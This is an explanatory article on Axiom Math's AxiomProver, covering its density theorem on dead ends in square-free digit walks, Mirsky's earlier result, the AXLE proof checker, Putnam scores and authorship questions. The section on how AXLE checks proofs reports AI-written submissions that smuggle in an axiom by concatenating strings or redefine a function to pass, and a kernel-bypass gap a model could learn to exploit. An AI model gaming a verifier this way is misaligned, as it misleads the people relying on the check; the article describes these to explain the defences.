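For a prime p above z, at most X/p² + 1 of the numbers N up to X make 10N + d divisible by p². Only primes up to about √(10X) matter, since the square of any larger prime exceeds 10N + d. The sum of 1/p² over all primes above z is less than 1/z, so for each digit d, at most X/z values of N, plus a few times √X, make 10N + d divisible by the square of such a prime. The same bound holds for N itself, so the ten digits and N together account for a share of at most about 11/z of the numbers up to X, which is negligible when z is large.

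The primes up to z produce a pattern that repeats with period M, the product of their squares. If M is much smaller than X, the share of allowed numbers up to X is very close to the product of the factors 1 − ν/p². So z has to grow with X, but slowly enough to keep M small. The researchers let z grow like the square root of ln X. They conclude that the number of dead ends up to X is

1.317 × 10⁻⁹ · X, with an error of at most a constant times X/√(ln X).

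This is enough to prove that the density exists and has the stated value, but the error term is very weak. If the constant were 1, the error would be larger than the main term until X had about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ digits.

Calculating the density from the formula requires high precision because the 1,024 terms, some as large as a half, cancel almost completely. Nine correct decimal places are not enough to show whether the sum is zero. Splitting the calculation into cases, according to which digits 4, 9 and 25 rule out, and adding them up gives the same value, 1.317 × 10⁻⁹, without the cancellation.

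### What the system had to find

According to *Dead ends in square-free digit walks*, Axiom Math's page accompanying the Lean files, AxiomProver started with the same three kinds of file as for Fel's conjecture. This time the task in the problem description was to find the density in every base b ≥ 2, and AxiomProver had to find the formula itself.

That is harder than proving a known formula, but easier than it may sound. Number theorists routinely expect the density of numbers satisfying conditions of this kind to be a product over primes, and inclusion–exclusion is the obvious way to handle a list of failures.

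A general base b adds two complications. If a prime p divides b, appending a digit affects divisibility by p² irregularly, as it does for 2 and 5 in base ten. If p² is smaller than b, a single square can rule out two or more digits. Both problems affect only finitely many primes, and the formula still works because it depends only on how many remainders N must avoid.

### Whether a walk can go on forever

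The theorem does not settle the question Miller and colleagues asked. Dead ends are much rarer than their model suggested, which makes an infinite walk look even more likely. But the density is measured over all whole numbers, and the numbers a walk can reach are a small and shrinking minority of them. Because that minority has density zero, it could in principle consist largely of dead ends.

Miller and colleagues counted the numbers that a square-free walk can reach from a one-digit start. There are 6 with one digit, 39 with two, 251 with three, 1,601 with four and 2,568,499 with eight. The count grows by a factor of about 6.3 with each extra digit, while the count of all numbers grows tenfold, so the reachable share falls and is below 3 percent by eight digits.

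Every number has at most ten extensions, so an infinite walk from a one-digit number exists unless this count eventually drops to zero. The count rises steadily over eight digits and shows no sign of dropping to zero, but that doesn't prove it never will.

The conjecture still appears to be open. *On digit-appending walks along linear recurrences*, an October 2026 paper by Mosahab, Boyyakar and colleagues, including Miller, proves that a walk along the Fibonacci numbers must stop, in any base, if there is a limit on how many digits each step can add. Without a limit, infinite walks exist. The paper mentions the earlier work on square-free numbers but reports no proof of an infinite square-free walk.

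### Mirsky's theorem

After Axiom Math released the paper, Kannan Soundararajan, a number theorist at Stanford University, pointed out that Mirsky had obtained the result in 1947. The company added a note to its page acknowledging this and crediting Soundararajan. It also corrected the paper, which now cites Mirsky, and did not submit it to a journal.

Mirsky's paper is a five-page article in *The Quarterly Journal of Mathematics*, "Note on an asymptotic formula connected with r-free integers". A number is r-free if no r-th power of a prime divides it, so the 2-free numbers are the square-free ones. Mirsky, in *On the frequency of pairs of square-free numbers with a given difference* (1949), summarizes what the earlier article proved. Fix distinct whole numbers k₁, …, kₛ. Then the number of n up to x for which n + k₁, …, n + kₛ are all r-free is

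A · x, with an error of at most a constant times x^(2/(r + 1) + ε),

where ε is any positive number, however small, and A is a constant that can be written as a product over the primes.

For example, the density of numbers n for which n and n + 1 are both square-free is the product of 1 − 2/p² over all primes, about 0.3226. This number is also in the last row of the base-2 table, because in both cases there are two remainders to avoid for every prime.

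The problem predates 1947. Mirsky, in *Generalizations of a Problem of Pillai*, credits S. S. Pillai with a 1936 formula for the square-free case, with an error of at most a constant times x/ln x. Mirsky's article extended this to r-free numbers and reduced the error, to roughly x^(2/3) for square-free numbers. Both error bounds are stronger than the X/√(ln X) in the paper on dead ends.

The 1947 theorem, as Mirsky summarizes it, concerns numbers of the form n + k, while a digit walk involves numbers of the form 10N + d, so it is not exactly the theorem about dead ends. The same argument works for dead ends if you recount the remainders with the factor of 10 included and then combine the results by inclusion–exclusion. A specialist would probably regard this as an exercise, so it was reasonable for Axiom to give up its claim to a new result.

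Mirsky came closer still in 1949, when he remarked near the end of his article on pairs that its method also works for pairs of the form q₁n + k₁ and q₂n + k₂. That covers base 2 completely. Every even square-free number is 4j + 2 for some j, and adding the digit 1 in base 2 gives 8j + 5. The density of dead ends is therefore the density of square-free numbers of the form 4j + 2, minus the density of those for which 8j + 5 is also square-free.

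### Correctness and novelty

Mosahab and colleagues call Mirsky's work "seemingly-forgotten". It would have been hard to find by searching for the problem as Axiom had posed it, because Mirsky's titles mention r-free integers and a problem of Pillai, but not digits, walks or dead ends. Someone who knew the area could recognize the theorem from its form, as Soundararajan did.

No one had been trying to solve this exact problem. Miller and colleagues wanted to know how long the walks last, and the chance of a dead end was one step in their calculation. Axiom's researchers turned it into a question about density. The figure of 1.317 × 10⁻⁹ may well be new, since there was little reason to calculate it before. But the question was not open in any useful sense if a published method answers it with minor changes.

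Lean could not have caught this, because its kernel checks a proof the same way whether the theorem is new or 79 years old. A theorem's absence from Mathlib doesn't show that it is new either, since it can still be in a textbook. Establishing that a result is new requires searching the literature or asking specialists. Other AI systems that rediscovered published results ran into the same problem.

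The precedent makes the result weaker evidence of originality, though it doesn't affect the proof's validity. Arguments that combine the Chinese remainder theorem with a bound on large primes have been standard for decades, so a language model's training data probably includes many of them, whether or not it includes Mirsky's article.

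## How does AxiomProver find and check a proof?

AxiomProver starts from a few short text files. When it succeeds, it returns two Lean files, one with the formal statement and one with the proof. Axiom has published these files for its results, so anyone can check them. The company has disclosed much less about how the system finds the proof.

### One run from start to finish

According to *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the run on the Chen–Gendron identity needed only two input files. The first, `task.md`, contained the identity in ordinary mathematical language. The second, `.environment`, had the single line `lean-4.26.0`. The version matters because Lean and Mathlib change often, and a proof written for one version may fail on another.

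AxiomProver then produced two files without further input:

- `problem.lean` has the definitions and the theorem, translated into Lean.
- `solution.lean` has the complete proof, including any extra lemmas it needs.

Other runs followed the same pattern with small changes, such as the separate file of definitions for Fel's conjecture. According to Axios, Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, said the system took roughly 24 hours to prove some of the open problems.

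AxiomProver can also work from a proof that people have already written. Huang (2026) proved a theorem in combinatorics in *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv*, and Kenny Lau of Axiom added an appendix about the Lean version. The input included a draft of the paper containing the proof, and the whole task was "Prove Theorem 1.2", so AxiomProver had to translate an argument into Lean but didn't have to find one. Both kinds of run produce the same two files, so you have to look at the input to tell the runs apart.

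### What Axiom has disclosed about the system

Axiom Math calls AxiomProver an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover" in *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the page for the system's proofs from a student competition. An agent is usually a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. A multi-agent system runs several agents, and an ensemble combines several models. The page doesn't explain how the agents share the work.

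Axiom's *Attacking Hard Open Problems* describes the company's prover as "empowered by reinforcement learning and formal verification". In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks, receives a reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Lean allows this reward to be given automatically. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a typical training step, a model writes thousands of candidate proofs and a checker tests each one. The checker has to be strict, because a model rewarded for proofs containing `sorry` would learn to write `sorry`.

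Axiom checks proofs with one of the 14 tools in AXLE. The other tools take proofs apart, repair them and put them back together. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) report in *Releasing AXLE* that Axiom used AXLE to train its own models and to solve open conjectures, including Fel's.

Xin and colleagues demonstrate how these tools work together on a small lemma, which states that the greatest common divisor of 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 divides 2(m − n):

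1. A language model drafts a proof with two intermediate claims. One is that the common divisor divides the difference between the two odd numbers, and the other is that this difference equals 2(m − n). The draft doesn't compile.
2. AXLE turns each claim into a separate lemma and rewrites the main proof to use both lemmas.
3. The model proves the first lemma. A repair tool proves the second with `grind`, one of Lean's automatic proof methods, without calling the model.
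4. AXLE merges the pieces into one file and checks it against the original statement.

Only the first draft and the first lemma needed a language model. On a harder problem, an agent can split a lemma it cannot prove into smaller lemmas and repeat the process.

This example demonstrates AXLE and isn't a record of AxiomProver at work. AxiomProver probably does something similar, since Xin and colleagues describe AXLE as the infrastructure behind Axiom's proving efforts, and the finished proofs consist of many small lemmas. One of the competition proofs, for example, contains 78 theorems.

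ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* gives more detail, apparently based on an interview with Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive. In this account, Axiom starts with existing models, preferably open-source ones, and trains them further on a large collection of Lean proofs, many of them synthetic. The system splits goals into smaller ones and learns to backtrack when an approach fails. This fits what is known about AXLE. But the account is second-hand and gets names wrong, calling AXLE "AXL" and the Verina benchmark "Code Murina", so it is weak evidence for the details.

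In January 2026, Axiom said that a technical report on AxiomProver would follow. The AXLE paper of June describes the tools, not the prover. The papers and posts about the four results do not disclose:

- which models the system uses, or how large they are
- what data Axiom trained them on
- how the agents choose which lemmas to try, and when they give up
- how much computing each proof took, or what it cost
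- how many runs failed, on these problems or on others.

Outsiders can therefore check AxiomProver's proofs, but they can't repeat the runs that produced them.

### How AXLE checks a proof

A file can compile without proving the intended theorem, so AXLE's main checking tool, `verify_proof`, also compares the solution with the formal statement. It accepts the solution only if it compiles and passes four further tests:

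- It doesn't contain `sorry`.
- It uses no axioms except Lean's three standard ones.
- Its theorems match those in the formal statement.
- It has no declarations marked `unsafe`, a label that allows code to bypass the kernel.

The three standard axioms are ordinary assumptions in mathematics. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets related objects count as the same thing, as 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. `Classical.choice` selects an element from any type that has one. Together they imply the usual rule that every statement is either true or false.

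The test for axioms has to check more than the file's text. Xin and colleagues describe an AI-written submission from FormalQualBench, a benchmark by the company Math Inc., that added an axiom without containing the word "axiom". It joined the strings "ax" and "iom" while Lean was running. A text search would miss this, but `verify_proof` rejects it because the finished proof depends on an axiom that isn't on the list.

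Another trick is to redefine a name. A file can define its own function called `sqrt` that returns its input unchanged, and then prove that `sqrt 4 = 4`. Lean compiles this because the theorem is true for the new function, but `verify_proof` rejects it because the formal statement refers to Mathlib's square root.

The tool has a known gap. To save time, it assumes that the kernel has already checked everything in Lean's working environment. Someone who knows Lean's internals can bypass the kernel and insert a false statement, which `verify_proof` will accept. Two stricter tools, Comparator and SafeVerify, run the declarations through the kernel again.

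Xin and colleagues compared all three on 1,000 requests from AXLE's normal traffic:

| Tool | Median time | Agreement with `verify_proof` |
|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 seconds | – |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 992 of 999 |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 938 of 938 |

Comparator ran out of time on the other 62 requests. In all seven disagreements with SafeVerify, it rejected a solution because of how Lean names private helper lemmas, although the main theorem was the same. The gap therefore seems to matter little for ordinary AI-written proofs. It would matter more if a model learned to exploit it during training, because AXLE would then reward the exploit.

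Readers can also run these checks themselves. In the appendix to Huang's paper, Lau explains how to do this on AXLE's website, where the reader chooses the Lean version and pastes `problem.lean` into one box and `solution.lean` into the other. For Fel's conjecture, the files from Chen and colleagues now include a command for Comparator, an independent checker for readers who don't want to rely on Axiom's own.

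### Reading a formal statement

AXLE takes `problem.lean` as given, so a person has to compare that file with the intended claim. For the Chen–Gendron identity, the claim is that Nₖ(n), a count of certain pairs of numbers, equals Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n), where Fₖ is a sum of rounded fractions. The formal statement has two definitions and a theorem:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `countingFunctionN (k n : ℕ) : ℕ` | Define Nₖ(n), which takes two natural numbers and gives a natural number. |
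| `let m := (k - 1) / 2` | Let m be (k − 1)/2. |
| `Finset.Icc 1 m ×ˢ Finset.Icc 1 m` | Take all pairs of whole numbers from 1 to m. |
| `m + 1 ≤ p.1 + p.2` | Keep a pair only if its numbers add up to at least m + 1, |
| `p.2 % k = (n * p.1) % k` | and if the second number and n times the first leave the same remainder on division by k. |
| `Finset.card` | Count the remaining pairs. |
| `floorSumF (k a : ℕ) : ℕ` | Define Fₖ(a), with the same m. |
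| `∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 m, (a * i + m) / k` | Add up (ai + m)/k, rounded down, for i from 1 to m. |
| `3 ≤ k` and `Odd k` | Assume that k is odd and at least 3. |
| `Nat.Coprime n k` and `Nat.Coprime (n + 1) k` | Assume that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. |
| `(countingFunctionN k n : ℤ)` | Then Nₖ(n), as an integer, equals |
| `(floorSumF k (n + 1) : ℤ) - (floorSumF k n : ℤ)` | Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n). |

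Several details need care, and Chen and colleagues explain most of them in their appendix.

The first is division. The paper's definition of Fₖ(a) rounds each fraction down, but the Lean version leaves out the rounding symbol because division of natural numbers in Lean always rounds down. For k = 5, the Lean definitions give F₅(2) − F₅(1) = 1 − 0 = 1, which is the correct count. With exact division, the difference would be 2 − 7/5 = 3/5, and the theorem would be false. The same rule applies to (k − 1)/2, but it changes nothing there because k is odd.

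The second is subtraction, which stops at zero for natural numbers. The symbol ℤ stands for the integers, and writing `: ℤ` after each sum converts it to an integer before the subtraction. The natural-number version would also have been correct here, since Fₖ(n + 1) is never smaller than Fₖ(n), but the conversion saves the reader from checking this.

A reader should also check that the assumptions don't contradict each other. Here they don't, because k = 5 and n = 1 satisfy all of them. The identity holds without the two assumptions about common factors. AxiomProver put an underscore in front of their names, which is Lean's convention for an assumption that the proof never uses.

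Finally, n is a natural number in Lean, while the conjecture allows any integer. The Lean version still covers every integer, because Nₖ(n) depends only on the remainder when n is divided by k. Adding a large enough multiple of k to a negative n makes it nonnegative without changing the count.

Someone who knows a little Lean can do all this in a few minutes. It is harder when the definitions are longer or, as with Fel's conjecture, differ from the usual ones.

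### The Putnam competition

The most detailed figures on AxiomProver's performance come from the Putnam, an annual mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It has 12 problems, six in each of two three-hour sessions. In December 2025, a proctor sent Axiom the problems after each session began, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). AxiomProver solved eight by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days.

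| Problem | Subject | Solved in time? | Minutes | Tokens | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | A game with strings of digits | Yes | 165 | 8 million | 1,333 |
| A4 | Matrices that commute | Yes | 107 | 8 million | 960 |
| A5 | Counting permutations | No | 518 | 9.1 million | 2,054 |
| A6 | Powers of 2 dividing terms of a sequence | No | 259 | 16 million | 588 |
| B1 | Colouring the points of the plane | Yes | 270 | 7 million | 1,386 |
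| B2 | Centres of mass | Yes | 65 | 2 million | 417 |
| B4 | An inequality for tables of numbers | No | 112 | 249,000 | 1,061 |

The system used about 105 million tokens and 45 hours over all 12 problems. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes.

Axiom Math lists B1 and B5 as solved during the competition, at 270 and 354 minutes, but the second session lasted only 180 minutes. Axiom Math doesn't explain the discrepancy. The times may be totals for work that ran in parallel, or they may come from a later run.

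As with the theorem on primes, the length of a Lean proof doesn't reflect its difficulty. For A5, Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver had the same idea, which was to cut a permutation at its largest or smallest number and treat the two parts separately. A person can explain the argument in a couple of paragraphs, but the Lean version has 2,054 lines. The Lean proof for A6 is less than a third as long, yet nearly all of Axiom's mathematicians failed to solve A6, including one who recognized the right method.

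A4 is better evidence that the system can find an idea. The problem is to find the smallest k for which 2,025 k × k matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes only with itself and its two neighbours. Axiom's mathematicians had constructed circles of up to ten matrices. AxiomProver took each matrix to be a projection onto a line. Two such projections commute only if their lines are perpendicular or identical, so the problem becomes arranging 2,025 lines in three-dimensional space so that only neighbours are perpendicular. That is possible, so k = 3 is enough. Most of the Lean proof checks the arrangement.

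AxiomProver's score of 12 out of 12 is not comparable with a student's, because it includes four solutions found after time ran out. Each problem is worth 10 points, so the eight solutions found in time would have earned 80. In Thought Economics' *Superintelligent AI Mathematician*, Hong gives the score as 90, which doesn't match the eight solutions on Axiom's list. Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*, a podcast page from June 2026, lists 110 out of 120 for the top undergraduates and 103 for a DeepSeek model, and notes that nobody knows what they would have scored with more time.

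The results also don't show how reliably AxiomProver solves such problems, since Axiom released one proof for each. In a related discussion on the Lean forum, *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026), Joseph Myers suggested that several AI systems should make many independent attempts at each problem, to compare how often each system finds a given approach and how long it takes.

Hong has also reported a score of 187 out of 189 on Verina, a benchmark in which a system writes a program and proves that it is correct. But according to Latent Space, the Putnam result was the only benchmark score Axiom had officially published as of June. Both tests consist of self-contained tasks known to have solutions, whereas an open conjecture may be false or need mathematics that nobody has developed.

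### Success rates on open problems

The four February results don't give a success rate, because Axiom hasn't said how many other problems it tried. Axios reported that by late May the company had released eight papers and was preparing six more, but those figures leave out failed attempts. Axiom also chose problems that looked promising. For its test on Fel's conjecture, it wanted a problem that was within Mathlib's reach and likely to have a neat formula as its answer. The success rate on such problems would probably be higher than on open problems in general.

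The best evidence so far is a May 2026 test in which Chen, Ono and Zhang gave AxiomProver all ten conjectures from a single paper. *Reciprocals of partition polynomials* (Chen, Ono and Zhang, 2026) reports the outcome for each.

The conjectures are about partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum. Cristina Ballantine, George Beck, Brooke Feigon and Kathrin Maurischat had turned each partition into a polynomial by multiplying together a factor 1 + xⁱ for every part i. They then added up the reciprocals of these polynomials and studied the numerator and denominator of the result. For example, the partitions of 3 into odd parts are 3 and 1 + 1 + 1, which give

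1/(1 + x³) + 1/(1 + x)³ = (2x² + x + 2)/((1 + x³)(1 + x)²).

At x = −1, the numerator is 3. Conjecture 8 predicts that for partitions of n into odd parts, this value is always the largest odd divisor of 1 × 2 × … × n. For n = 3, the product is 6 and its largest odd divisor is 3.

| Conjectures | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 7 | Common factors of numerators and denominators | Proved |
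| 8, 9, 10 | Values of numerators at x = 1 or x = −1 | Proved, 10 in a corrected form |
| 6 | Pattern of the coefficients, for partitions into powers of 2 | Partly disproved; corrected form open |
| 1 | Whether the numerator can be factored | Open |
| 3, 4 | Patterns of the coefficients | Open |

AxiomProver found a counterexample to Conjecture 6, which was that the square of each coefficient is at least the product of its two neighbours. For n = 4, three consecutive coefficients are 18, 18 and 20, and 18² = 324 is less than 18 × 20 = 360. Ballantine and colleagues replied that they had meant to exclude n = 4 and n = 5, and the corrected conjecture is still open.

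AxiomProver succeeded on six of the ten conjectures. Conjectures 5 and 7 are equivalent, as Ballantine and colleagues had already noted, so five out of nine is a fairer count. The successes were concentrated in two families of closely related questions, where the original paper had done some of the groundwork. AxiomProver proved every conjecture about common factors and special values, but none about factoring the numerator or the pattern of its coefficients.

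The difficulty of these problems is also unclear. Ballantine and colleagues posted their paper on 11 May, and the paper by Chen and colleagues is dated 19 May. The proofs are therefore unlikely to have been in the system's training data, but other mathematicians had had only eight days to look for them. The published proofs are elementary and fill a few pages. Chen and colleagues don't say how many attempts AxiomProver made at each conjecture or how long it spent on the ones it failed to prove, so the test can't show whether more computing time would have helped.

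## What did the mathematicians do, and what did the system do?

In all four projects, AxiomProver found the main argument and wrote the Lean proof. People chose the questions, put them into ordinary mathematical language, judged whether the answers were new and wrote the papers. In January, Axiom had summed up its way of working as "humans pose problems, machines find proofs". That is broadly accurate for the February results, though the split was a little different each time:

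| Stage | k-differentials | Fel's conjecture | Primes | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the question | Dawei Chen and Gendron | Fel | Axiom's mathematicians | Axiom's mathematicians, prompted by Miller and colleagues |
| Choosing it as a test | Dawei Chen suggested it to Ono | Axiom | Axiom | Axiom |
| Stating it in ordinary language | People | People | People | People, who left out the answer |
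| Finding the main idea | AxiomProver | AxiomProver | AxiomProver, from a statement that hints at the method | AxiomProver, including the formula |
| Formal statement and Lean proof | AxiomProver, for one identity | AxiomProver | AxiomProver, for the main theorem | AxiomProver |
| Work outside Lean | Jacobi-symbol step, geometry | Worked examples | Corollaries | Numerical values |
| Judging whether it was new | People, including an author of the conjecture | People, including a recent co-author of Fel's | People, with comments from three specialists | People, who missed Mirsky's 1947 paper |
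| Writing the paper | People | People | People | People |

The k-differentials project had an extra human step between its two phases. AxiomProver's answer to the bare conjecture contained the reduction to the sums Fₖ, which Chen and colleagues call "the key elusive step that had not been noticed earlier". People read that answer, decided which part to check, and then set the identity as a separate task in Lean.

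They also applied the idea to the geometry, where it gives a shorter rule for the parity of a k-differential on the sphere when k is odd. The rule uses the greatest common divisor of k and each halved order. It counts the halved orders for which exactly one of k and this divisor differs by 1 from a multiple of 8, and the parity is odd if the count is odd. For the 15-differential z⁶(z − 1)²(dz)¹⁵, the halved orders are 3, 1 and −19, and their greatest common divisors with 15 are 3, 1 and 1. Both 15 and 1 differ by 1 from a multiple of 8, but 3 doesn't, so the count is 1 and the parity is odd. This agrees with the longer calculation using prime factors.

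### How the choice of problem shaped the results

Dawei Chen brought his conjecture to Ono at the 2026 Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large conference held every January. He needed the answer for his own work. The paper followed about a month later, with Chen as one of its authors.

Axiom itself picked Fel's conjecture. In its post about the proof, Axiom says it was looking for a problem that was open, mathematically central, timely, likely to have a neat formula as its answer, and feasible to formalize in Lean. The conjecture was timely because of the polynomials Tₙ, which Ono had recently studied with Fel and Tewodros Amdeberhan. Chen and colleagues thank Fel and Amdeberhan for discussions.

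Feasibility is the most revealing item on that list. The researchers expected that a proof could avoid most of the theory of semigroups, syzygies and symmetric functions, and they couldn't count on finding much of that theory in Mathlib. That expectation is hard to form without some idea of how the proof might go. Ono was well placed to have one, since his paper with Amdeberhan and Fel already contained a key ingredient. There is no sign that anyone at Axiom had a proof in advance. But the choice relied on expert judgment about which methods were likely to work, and the system benefited from that judgment even if nobody gave it a hint.

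Axiom Math also believed the question about dead ends could be handled with Mathlib. Digit walks were a current topic, too. Scott Kominers had just written a paper on walks along the Fibonacci numbers, and he and Miller commented on an earlier version of Axiom's paper.

For the theorem on primes, the researchers both chose and wrote the question. They decided how far the shortened version of Kummer's test should go and what bound to ask for. A more ambitious range might have given the system a problem nobody can solve, and a much shorter one would have made the theorem less interesting. The researchers found a statement that was both provable and worth proving, which is a large part of research.

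The choice of problem also affected how much Lean checked. Axiom had selected Fel's conjecture and the dead ends problem with Mathlib in mind, and Lean checked their proofs in full. The Chen–Gendron conjecture came from a mathematician who wanted the answer. Its proof relies on two classical lemmas, which the researchers left out of the Lean project because they were testing discovery, "not library building".

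AxiomProver might still have been able to prove the lemmas. In the project on primes, it independently derived the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, which is also classical, because its proof required the theorem, though nobody had asked for it. The lemmas of Eisenstein and Gauss–Schering are probably no harder. The researchers chose where the computer check of the Chen–Gendron proof would stop, so the stopping point is poor evidence of what the system could not have proved.

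### What "autonomous" means

In the papers, "autonomous" means that nobody gave the system hints or corrected its work between input and output. Axiom's post on Fel's conjecture reports "Zero human involvement", but only "after kickoff".

The claim is that AxiomProver did all the work within that interval without human help. It had to interpret the question, write it in Lean, plan the argument, prove each lemma and repair its own mistakes. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, accepted this claim in the forum thread that Nguyễn had started. He wrote that, whatever people thought of the problem's difficulty, a machine had solved it "with no human involvement" and humanity now had an answer it seemed not to have had before.

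Fel spent years on the theory in which his conjecture makes sense. He defined the quantities Kₚ, calculated several of them and guessed the general formula, so it would be wrong to describe the whole project as having "zero human involvement". Some forum members objected when Axiom presented the result as "theory-building" mathematics. Buzzard said that AxiomProver had solved a problem "so that Fel could build a theory".

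Mathematicians also contribute to the system itself. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Ono said that he isn't an engineer and can't write the code, but that he thinks about how good mathematical practice might translate into code. "I help engineers understand how mathematicians perform their craft," he said. He had written three internal papers for them in the week before the interview. The interview took place after the February results, and he didn't connect this work to any particular proof. Still, a system that produces a proof without help can owe a good deal to what mathematicians have taught its engineers.

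People also decide which runs to publish. For the theorem on primes, Chen and colleagues report the main run separately from the experiments with extra tools, so the claim that the system worked without assistance doesn't apply to the constant C = 10. The papers on the other three results describe only the successful runs.

Outsiders cannot confirm that there were no hints. The public files show the system's input and output, but Axiom hasn't released a log of the run, which would be needed to show what happened in between. The account therefore rests on the word of people who work for the company, plus Dawei Chen in one case. Ono told Physics Today that he has shares in Axiom. I see no particular reason to doubt the account, which is specific and fairly careful about its limits.

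Axiom doesn't describe everything it publishes as autonomous. According to Axiom Math's *Selected publications*, an October 2026 theorem about polynomials in three variables came from "weeks of human–AI collaboration". For a result on the Collatz conjecture from the same month, the company asked AxiomProver to formalize and improve a theorem by Lech Mazur, and reports that the system "autonomously developed the refinement". The February results are closer to the second case.

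Human editing of the Lean files can also change how much of a proof is the system's own work. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, a later project on Robert Aumann's theorem about when rational people can hold different opinions, includes a "hand-cleaned" Lean proof. The repository keeps the system's raw output in a separate folder, so a reader can compare the two. For the February results, Axiom presents the published proofs as the system's own output.

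### From a Lean file to a paper

Most mathematicians cannot read a Lean proof. In all four projects, the researchers wrote the paper after the system had finished, and they report that they did so without AI. They explain that a paper should communicate ideas to people, whereas a Lean file only has to pass the kernel's check.

Some routine steps in a Lean file have no counterpart in ordinary mathematical writing. Lean distinguishes between the natural number 3, the integer 3 and the real number 3, so a proof has to convert between them, which a person does without noticing. The file must also establish that a quantity isn't zero before dividing by it. For the paper on primes, Chen and colleagues had to decide which of these details they could safely omit.

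Axiom's commentary on the Putnam competition describes a problem that requires the fact that cos x is at most 1 − 4x²/π² for x between 0 and π/2. Axiom says a graph makes this clear at a glance, but Lean can't use the graph, and this step became one of the most laborious parts of the proof.

Another problem, B4, asks for a proof of an inequality about a table of whole numbers. One of Axiom's mathematicians found a proof that can be drawn as a picture, matching each entry on the first nonzero diagonal with a different entry equal to 1 elsewhere in the table. Translating that picture into Lean would have been painful. AxiomProver found a different proof, which works through the properties of the rows and columns and is mostly bookkeeping.

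B1, about colouring the points of the plane, posed the opposite difficulty. AxiomProver found a geometric argument with intersecting circles but drew no diagram, and the mathematicians couldn't easily follow it until they had sketched the circles by hand. Reading a machine's proof can therefore take mathematical work, even when everyone already knows the proof is correct.

In their papers on the four results, the researchers explained the Lean files and added history, examples and consequences. For the result on primes, they derived the corollaries about class groups and K-groups, which are the main reason a number theorist would care about the theorem. For Fel's conjecture, they worked out three semigroups by hand and wrote a shorter derivation that a reader can follow without reading the code.

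Lean has checked the proof in the Lean file, but not the one in the paper. If the two differ, the Lean check still guarantees the theorem, but the written argument depends on its authors and referees. The preprint on Fel's conjecture contains a few small errors. Its definition of the alternating sums gives −15ⁿ for ⟨3, 5⟩, where the worked example correctly has 15ⁿ, and one line multiplies by n! where it should divide. Neither affects the result. Chen and colleagues thank the referees for corrections, so there were probably other errors.

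Ono regards pairing a readable proof with a computer-checked one as the purpose of the work. He told Axios that Axiom wants to publish "journal mathematics" in this form, and that as far as the company knows, nobody had brought this model to journals so explicitly before.

The arrangement also differs a little from the one Ono hopes for. In Physics Today, he estimated that crafting the solution takes 90 percent of a mathematician's mental effort but fills only about a third of a paper, while the rest restates or frames what is already known. He would like AI to take over much of the routine work, such as writing lemmas and checking for overlooked references. In February, AxiomProver wrote the lemmas but also crafted the solutions, while people handled the framing and the references.

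### Authorship and credit

The abstracts of the four papers credit AxiomProver with the proofs, and the sections on method also name it. It is not listed as an author on any of the papers.

The papers on Fel's conjecture, primes and dead ends each have 21 human authors in alphabetical order, with symbols for their roles. On Fel's conjecture, these are:

| Role | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical contributor | 3 | Evan Chen, Seewoo Lee, Ken Ono |
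| Mathematical and engineering contributor | 2 | Kenny Lau, Jujian Zhang |
| Engineering contributor | 14 | Includes Chris Cummins and GSM |
| Principal investigator | 2 | Letong (Carina) Hong, Shubho Sengupta |

GSM is apparently GasStationManager, the pseudonym of one of the two people Axiom named in January as leads for the prover. The other two papers list Ben Eltschig instead of GSM.

Mathematicians normally list authors alphabetically, which usually implies that everyone contributed to the argument. Here, two thirds of the authors are listed because they built the system that found the argument. That is closer to practice in experimental physics, where the people who build a detector often sign the papers that use it. The symbols show whom to ask about the mathematics, but not who wrote which part of the paper or who checked the formal statement.

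The paper on k-differentials follows the older convention of thanking engineers in the acknowledgements instead of naming them as authors. Its five authors are Dawei Chen and four of Axiom's mathematicians. The other three papers list the engineers as authors for the same work. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may reflect the habits of the field, since Chen, an outside mathematician, had to put his name to the result.

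Credit is harder to assign when the system improves on somebody's theorem. In its summary of the Collatz result, Axiom Math first writes that Kenny Lau "has sharpened a recent theorem", and a few sentences later that AxiomProver developed the refinement autonomously. Both may be fair, since Lau wrote the paper and is responsible for it. But a reader who saw only the first sentence would think Lau had found the improvement.

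## Who is behind Axiom, and what has the company done since?

Carina Hong founded Axiom in 2025, with Shubho Sengupta as chief technology officer. The company had been operating for about seven months when the February results came out. Since then it has raised another $200 million and moved from single conjectures to formalizing whole areas of mathematics in Lean.

### Founders and staff

Hong was born in Guangzhou, China, in 2001, according to 凤凰网's *Axiom宣布证明扩展黎曼假设，并找到广义拉马努金-彼得松猜想新证明路径* (2026). She studied mathematics and physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published nine papers and won the Morgan Prize, a North American award for undergraduate research in mathematics. After a master's degree in neuroscience at Oxford, she began a combined law degree and mathematics doctorate at Stanford in 2024, but left in her first year to build Axiom.

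Hong met Sengupta in a coffee shop near Stanford, where they spent hours talking about AI and mathematics, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). That article names both as founders, while investors tend to call only Hong the founder. The company dates from March 2025 but didn't start work until July. They began during that month's International Mathematical Olympiad with folding tables, no money and no code, Hong recalls in Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, an interview by one of her investors.

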